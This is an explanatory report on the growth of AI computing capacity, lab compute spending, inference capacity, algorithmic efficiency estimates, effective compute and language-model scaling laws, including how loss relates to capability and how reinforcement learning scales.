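A training run uses only part of the world's AI hardware. The rest serves customers, runs experiments or trains smaller models. Analysts measure the total in H100-equivalents. To convert a chip to this unit, they divide its rated speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

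Total capacity in this sense has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, and Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of it. The chip sales estimates behind the growth figure vary in quality. For the last quarter of 2023, the estimate of 422,000 H100s and H200s has a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000. According to the data file, the ranges for Huawei's chips should not be taken too literally, and some of the figures for Amazon's chips are more speculative.

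Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Estimated sales of the listed chips rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later. The H100 and H200 supplied 422,000 of the later total, up from 32,000. Companies were buying in bulk after the success of ChatGPT, and a much faster chip had just reached the market. Neither event can recur every year, so 2023 is a poor base for a forecast.

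Bogaart and colleagues also mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun to ship Rubin, its next generation, but recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Meanwhile, Google's chips have pushed the total up. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

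A slowdown in additions takes time to reach the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and that manufacturers added 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024. Take the stock at the end of 2024 as 1 unit. Tripling means that 2 units arrived in 2025, so 2 / 2.7 = 0.74 units arrived in 2024, and only 0.26 existed before that. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year and nobody scraps old chips, the stock develops as follows:

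| Year | Added | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.74 | 1 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 5 | 8 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6× |

The average of 3.3× a year since 2022 therefore overstates the current pace. The growth rate of total computing power must move towards that of the yearly additions, because the old stock soon becomes small compared with what is added each year.

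Training compute is the one series in which nobody has shown a slowdown, but one could easily go unnoticed in the data. If growth had dropped to 2.5× for the past year, the newest models would have used half the compute the trend predicts, and estimates are often off by that much for models whose developers disclose little. A slowdown would have to last two or three years, or be very sharp, before it clearly showed in the trend line.

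Side by side, the series look like this:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Has it slowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Not visibly |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× | 6.6 months | Not visibly |
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | Yes, to about 3× in 2025 |
| Capacity added per quarter, 2023 | 6× | 4.6 months | |
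| Capacity added per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Yes, from 6× |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months | Not visibly |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, which starts with a Google site of 80,000 H100-equivalents. Sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record since then. The next known step is smaller than the past trend suggests. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. Unless a larger site opens first, the record's doubling time over that period will be nearly 11 months.

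The computing power used in the largest training runs can grow faster than the world's total for some time, because even these runs use only a small part of it. Broadcom's shipments in a single quarter of 2026 exceeded the capacity of the world's largest data centre. But if training compute grows 5× a year and the total grows 2.5×, the gap between them halves every year, and a thousandfold gap closes in ten years.

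### What the laboratories spend

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These budgets cover experiments and serving customers as well as training. The cost of a single training run has grown at a similar rate.

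Spending on computing can rise faster than the amount of computing it buys. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that compute took 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% in the second. Revenue grew from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, so the compute bill rose by nearly 80% in one quarter, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. But Anthropic bought $5 billion of that compute under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, so part of the increase came from paying a higher price for the same hardware. Anthropic plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply, and its spending could then slow without any fall in the compute it uses.

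OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it rose by about a third. The company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

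Comparisons between laboratories are less certain than these growth rates. OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. Epoch AI can only estimate DeepMind's capacity at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI then, but its spending in late 2026, at an annual rate close to $40 billion, suggests that it has since closed much of the gap.

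### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

All these totals count arithmetic, but a chip that does twice as much arithmetic per second does not always produce text twice as fast. This difference matters for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power, measured on 8-bit numbers, grew 2.6-fold.

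The reason lies in how a language model writes. It first reads the whole input, and can process all the input tokens at the same time. This stage, called prefill, keeps the arithmetic units busy. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. For every new token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with a store of intermediate results for all the text so far, known as the KV cache. The time each stage takes is roughly the longer of two times:

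time = max(time for arithmetic, time to move data)

Epoch AI works this through for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens requires reading them 1,000 times. If the rack serves 100 users at once, each with an input of 8,000 tokens, moving the data needed to write 1,000 tokens for each user takes about 920 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes at most 50. Doubling the memory speed would therefore nearly halve the time this stage takes, while doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would hardly shorten it.

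Operators can use the idle arithmetic units by serving more users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them, or by processing the next users' inputs while the current answers are still in progress. For requests of this length, arithmetic becomes the limit at around 870 users per rack. Longer inputs reduce how many tokens the same hardware can produce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000, a length typical of heavier agent work.

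The speed of the connections between chips matters too. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, so no single chip can hold all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6. The operator has to spread the model over several chips. These exchange intermediate results for every token, so a slow connection delays all of them.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index to account for this. The index, which Li describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. New chips have improved in memory and communication by more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Each unit of rated computing power in the world's stock could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6).

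The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. In May 2026 Epoch AI had estimated that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year and its computing power 3.4×, a much smaller difference. When it modelled inference for a fixed model, capacity grew about 3.4× a year for both short and long inputs, because computing power grows more slowly than bandwidth and so sets the limit in the long run. The 4.6-fold rise covers a single year, and the measure also includes communication between chips. If computing power does become the limit, capacity for agents will eventually grow no faster than it does, unless developers make models that need less of it.

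## Better algorithms and effective compute

Developers also learn to train equally good models with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an older method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a newer one needs 10²³, efficiency has risen tenfold. Estimates of its growth range from under 2× to 60× a year, a much wider range than estimates for chips or training compute. Some of the measured gain may come from growth in compute itself.

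### Holding performance fixed

The method is simplest for image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer networks until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through that set. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. This means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year. The 44-fold gain is based on all 90 of AlexNet's training passes. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

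Language models are harder to compare, because researchers have not tested old and new ones consistently on the same benchmarks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore fitted a formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It predicts a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

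N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, t is the time in years since a reference date, and A, B, a, b, α and β are fitted constants. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) make each parameter and each token contribute more as time passes. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

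Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a possible bias in this approach. The formula treats all models from the same year as having equally good algorithms. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the fit attributes part of their advantage to compute and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less compute than their rivals, the fit overstates algorithmic progress.

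### Estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a faster rate, about 6× a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share the same methods and data but differ in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Dividing by k makes this factor very sensitive to its value. The factor is 4 with the Llama 2 value of 0.20, and 20 with the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12.

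Two other estimates are closer to the older rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a rate of 3.5× a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They found that progress common to all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute.

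The highest estimate, 16× to 60× a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the models that have reached a given level of capability with the least compute so far. These models are exceptional, since efficiency varies widely even within one company. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for release date, a company's model at the 90th percentile turns compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The estimate therefore reflects the compute needed to match an old result, which can fall much faster than the compute needed to achieve a new one.

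| Estimate | Models | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Models with measured task lengths | 3.5× | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier language models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
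| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | | 16× to 60× |

Summaries of this evidence also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, one of them for running models instead of training them, and gets 2.5× with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. A rate of several times a year seems likely, but the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

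### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A training run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. In an early calculation of this kind, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold rise in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero by a 25-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

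Genewein and colleagues get their estimate of roughly tenfold growth a year by multiplying the yearly factors for compute per dollar, spending on hardware and algorithmic efficiency:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round 11.25× a year down to 10× to be conservative. Over a decade, this makes a threefold difference, with growth of 10 billion times instead of 32 billion. They cite Hernandez and Brown among the sources for the factor of 3, but that study's rate of 1.7× would reduce the product to 6.3× a year. The 2024 estimate for language models supports a factor of 3 much better.

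The next table varies one factor at a time and keeps the other two at DeepMind's values. The range for compute per dollar is the confidence interval from recent chip sales. The low value for spending is Epoch AI's 2.5× growth in the computing power of chips sold, divided by the 1.49× gain in compute per dollar. The high value is the growth in the cost of frontier training runs.

| Factor | Low | High | Growth in effective compute per year |
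|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.36× | 1.66× | 10× to 12× |
| Spending | 1.7× | 3.5× | 7.7× to 16× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8× | 5.3× | 6.8× to 20× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Epoch AI | 2× | 50× | 7.5× to 188× |

If the errors in the first three rows are independent and the ranges are roughly comparable, combining the rows gives growth of about 6× to 22× a year. Over ten years, that compounds to between 60 million-fold and 27 trillion-fold. Tenfold a year is a reasonable central figure, but a forecast for a particular date can easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

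### Why the factors may depend on each other

Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic gains assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small language models. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They also removed later improvements to the Transformer one by one, and found that most of these saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

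The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. The reason lies in how fast each design improves. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as p × C^(−α) for the old design and as q × C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(β/α). The gain in efficiency is then

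gain = constant × C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant and can be multiplied by compute. If β/α is 1.35 and compute grows 4.1× a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or 1.6, each year, even without any new invention.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one common type of Transformer gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM as developers scale it up. Its advantage over a standard Transformer stays constant at twofold, so the growth rate is zero.

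It also matters for forecasts. In the example above, effective compute relative to the old design grows 4.1 × 1.64, or 6.7× a year. If growth in physical compute slowed to 2× a year, a forecaster who kept the algorithmic factor at 1.64× would expect effective compute to grow 3.3×. But the algorithmic factor would fall to 2^0.35, or 1.27×, and effective compute would grow only 2.5×. Effective compute would stop growing if physical compute did.

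How much of the historical gain depends on scale is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade, though they caution that no gain even half that large appears in their data. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023 and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should train large models on more text per parameter. However, the comparison rests on LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, which they extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as conclusively established, and describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising capability once they outrun the available training compute. The experiments support a dependence on scale at the sizes tested, but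 its strength at the frontier remains uncertain.

Gains from hardware and algorithms can also overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, gives the example of a new chip that runs faster with lower-precision numbers, which engineers can use only after adapting the training method. An analyst who counts the speedup as both a hardware gain and an algorithmic gain, and then multiplies the two, counts it twice.

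### What the measure leaves out

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a September 2026 experiment that combined training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest methods gave 3.7-fold. If these gains multiplied, they would total 44-fold, but using both together gave only about 15-fold over six years. That is 1.57× a year, well below the 2.8× a year from the historical data. Small models may miss gains that appear only at scale, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Large models may also benefit less from carefully filtered text, so the split between data and methods could be quite different at the frontier.

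Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, distorts the measure further. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its larger predecessor, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it is not evidence that the same methods would make the largest models thirty times as efficient.

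Estimates of effective compute also omit reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for correct answers or completed tasks. This stage has produced models that reason at length before they answer. Developers publish too little about the compute it uses for outsiders to estimate a trend. Epoch AI puts the gain in effective compute from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks. These models also use more compute for every answer, which a measure based on training compute does not count.

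For some abilities, no older method provides a meaningful baseline for compute. Hernandez and Brown could measure gains only from AlexNet onward, so their 44-fold figure leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods, and they consider it too low. They suggest that an earlier game-playing program could have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. For brute-force search, the figure would be astronomical. Effective compute can express such a breakthrough only as an enormous multiplier that nobody could check, because nobody could run the older method at that scale.

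### Separating better algorithms from greater scale

Researchers could separate the two by training old and new methods at several scales, on the same data and with equally careful tuning. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, parallel lines would mean that the algorithmic gain is independent of scale, while lines that spread apart would mean that part of the gain comes from scaling. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the related question of whether the factor by which 2020 algorithms need more compute to match the performance of 2024 algorithms is the same as the factor by which 2024 algorithms need less compute to match the performance of 2020 algorithms. The two factors can differ if the gain depends on scale.

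Such experiments need to be much larger than those run so far. The largest runs in the 2026 data experiment used about one fifty-millionth of the estimated compute of Grok 4. Training an LSTM with 10²³ FLOP would directly test the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the training would take about 81,000 H100-hours, which a large laboratory could afford. The actual cost would be higher because an LSTM processes text one step at a time, which makes poor use of parallel chips.

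A slowdown in the growth of training compute would also test whether algorithms are an independent factor. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Dependence on scale cannot explain that improvement, but better data can. The case for independence would be much stronger if training compute levelled off for several years and efficiency kept rising at its old rate.

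## How capability depends on compute: scaling laws

The second premise of the forecast requires that capability increase predictably with compute. Researchers have measured a predictable relation over many orders of magnitude, but it is between compute and loss, a language model's average error in predicting text. Lower loss usually comes with greater capability, but since 2024 developers have also found ways to improve models that leave loss almost unchanged.

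### What loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability: 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Averaging over the n tokens of a text that the model did not see in training gives

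loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token)

Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^loss. A loss of 1.97 gives a perplexity of 7.2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. Pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of lowering the loss.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power of compute, model size and amount of training text. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the results lay close to straight lines, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Developers could therefore use small, cheap training runs to estimate how well a large, expensive one would perform. Kaplan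 and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that developers should increase model size and text in equal proportion. To test this they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute on far less text. They summarised their results in a formula:

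L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because even a perfect reader couldn't always guess the next word. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. Together they make up the reducible loss. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If the supply of text stopped growing, the third term would stop shrinking, however large the model became.

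The published values of these constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the third term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. The flawed fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in DeepMind's paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the analysis under a range of disturbances and confirmed its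 advice.

### What five times the compute buys

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against text. The reducible loss is lowest when

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

This keeps the two penalties in a fixed ratio, and both then shrink at the same rate as compute C grows:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178)

For Chinchilla, which used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the corrected formula gives a penalty of 0.082 for model size and 0.075 for text, for a total loss of 1.974. Ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and as much text. The penalties then fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and the total loss to 1.921. The reducible loss falls by a third, but the total loss falls by less than 3%, and perplexity falls from 7.2 to 6.8.

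At 5× a year, the recent growth rate for frontier language models, each year's extra compute removes 25% of the reducible loss that is left:

| Year | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 1 | 5 | 0.118 | 1.935 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.088 | 1.905 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.066 | 1.883 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.050 | 1.867 | 0.017 |
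| 5 | 3,125 | 0.037 | 1.855 | 0.012 |

As compute grows exponentially, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so the absolute improvement gets smaller every year. Each halving of the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, or 2.4 years at this rate of growth. If compute stopped growing, the loss would stop falling unless developers found better methods or data.

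The last rows of the table are not very reliable. The standard error of E is 0.03, nearly as large as the whole reducible loss in year 5, so the formula can't determine how much further the loss could fall at that scale. The formula was also fitted to training runs thousands of times smaller than the ones in those rows.

### Small falls in loss, large gains in ability

Multiplying compute by 3,000 lowers the loss only from 1.974 to 1.855, but a small fall in loss can reflect a large improvement on the tokens that matter. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in every hundred decides whether an argument is correct, and that training raises the probability the model gives the right choice there from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or 2.2, while the average falls by only 0.022, which equals the entire fall in year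 3 of the table. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the average by the same amount, so the size of the fall alone doesn't show what a model has learned.

Long tasks magnify small improvements as well. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. The next table assumes that the error rate starts at 5% per step and falls by a third with each tenfold rise in compute, as the reducible loss does.

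| Compute | Error per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 71% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 86% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 91% | 38% |

On the 100-step task the first model almost always fails and the last succeeds more than a third of the time, although nothing abrupt has happened to the error rate. (Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than this, but one early mistake can also spoil everything after it.)

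The example also shows how diminishing returns on one scale can become exponential growth on another. Under these assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete half the time grows by about 50% with each tenfold rise in compute. If compute grows 5× a year, the number of steps grows by 33% a year and doubles every 2.4 years. O'Neill and colleagues report that task difficulty doubles every seven months, which is four times as fast, so larger Chinchilla-style training runs alone can't account for it.

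Such thresholds are central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. On arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring. On one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported cases appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, one of which gives no credit for an answer with a single wrong character. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement became gradual.

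They are right about the shape of many of these curves, but a nearly correct sum is useless to people who need a correct one. The scoring method also doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under measures that give partial credit.

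Forecasters can predict a model's loss much better than they can predict which abilities that loss will bring. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity on OpenAI's own test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

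### Where the simple laws break

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and some measured curves bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues collected many examples in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), including models whose error falls, rises and falls again as they grow. They proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With a single bend it reads

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

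Here y is the error and x is the compute, model size or amount of text. Well below the point d, the part of the error above the floor a falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. The formula fits a wide range of data, but each bend adds three adjustable constants, which makes the fit less impressive. If the bend is sharp, training runs well below d contain almost no information about the bend. Forecasters have the same trouble with an S-curve whose ceiling lies far above the data.

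The best formula is uncertain even where the curve looks smooth. *Skaling* (2026) tests a variant of the Chinchilla law against the original. When the researchers fitted both to a limited selection of training runs, the variant's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the original's, but the errors were nearly equal when they used the full set. The Chinchilla formula summarizes experiments well, but nobody has derived it from a theory that would guarantee it holds at a thousand times the scale.

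### Higher scores at the same loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the loss of their successive models, which developers had long kept secret. Comparing these losses with capability scores casts doubt on the use of loss as a measure of intelligence. The figures below come from a post by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores use Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

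| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. If one company's method splits the same passage into 1.3 times as many tokens, its average loss per token is lower by a factor of 1.3 even when its model predicts the passage equally well. Within each company, though, differences in loss clearly do not account for the differences in score. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, while GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores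 12 points lower.

Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The loss figures don't capture this gain because they describe each model before that stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

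Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist finds that the acceleration was at first confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster, by a similar factor, in late 2025. This timing suggests that reinforcement learning gave each company a one-time increase in its rate of progress, which came later for Anthropic. However, the data for individual companies are sparse, and other causes, such as AI tools that help with the research, could have contributed.

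### The returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI published the best-known measurements when it introduced o1 in September 2024. Its charts plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose along a roughly straight line, whether the extra compute went into reinforcement learning or into longer reasoning at run time. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

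Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Using 100 times as much run-time compute for reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning would therefore need a 10,000-fold increase to match the effect of 100 times the reasoning. Ord also used earlier estimates that 1,000 times the run-time compute has about the same effect as 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the step from one generation of GPT to the next. On those estimates, reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same improvement. At 5× a year, that would take 8.6 years, compared with 2.9 years for a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

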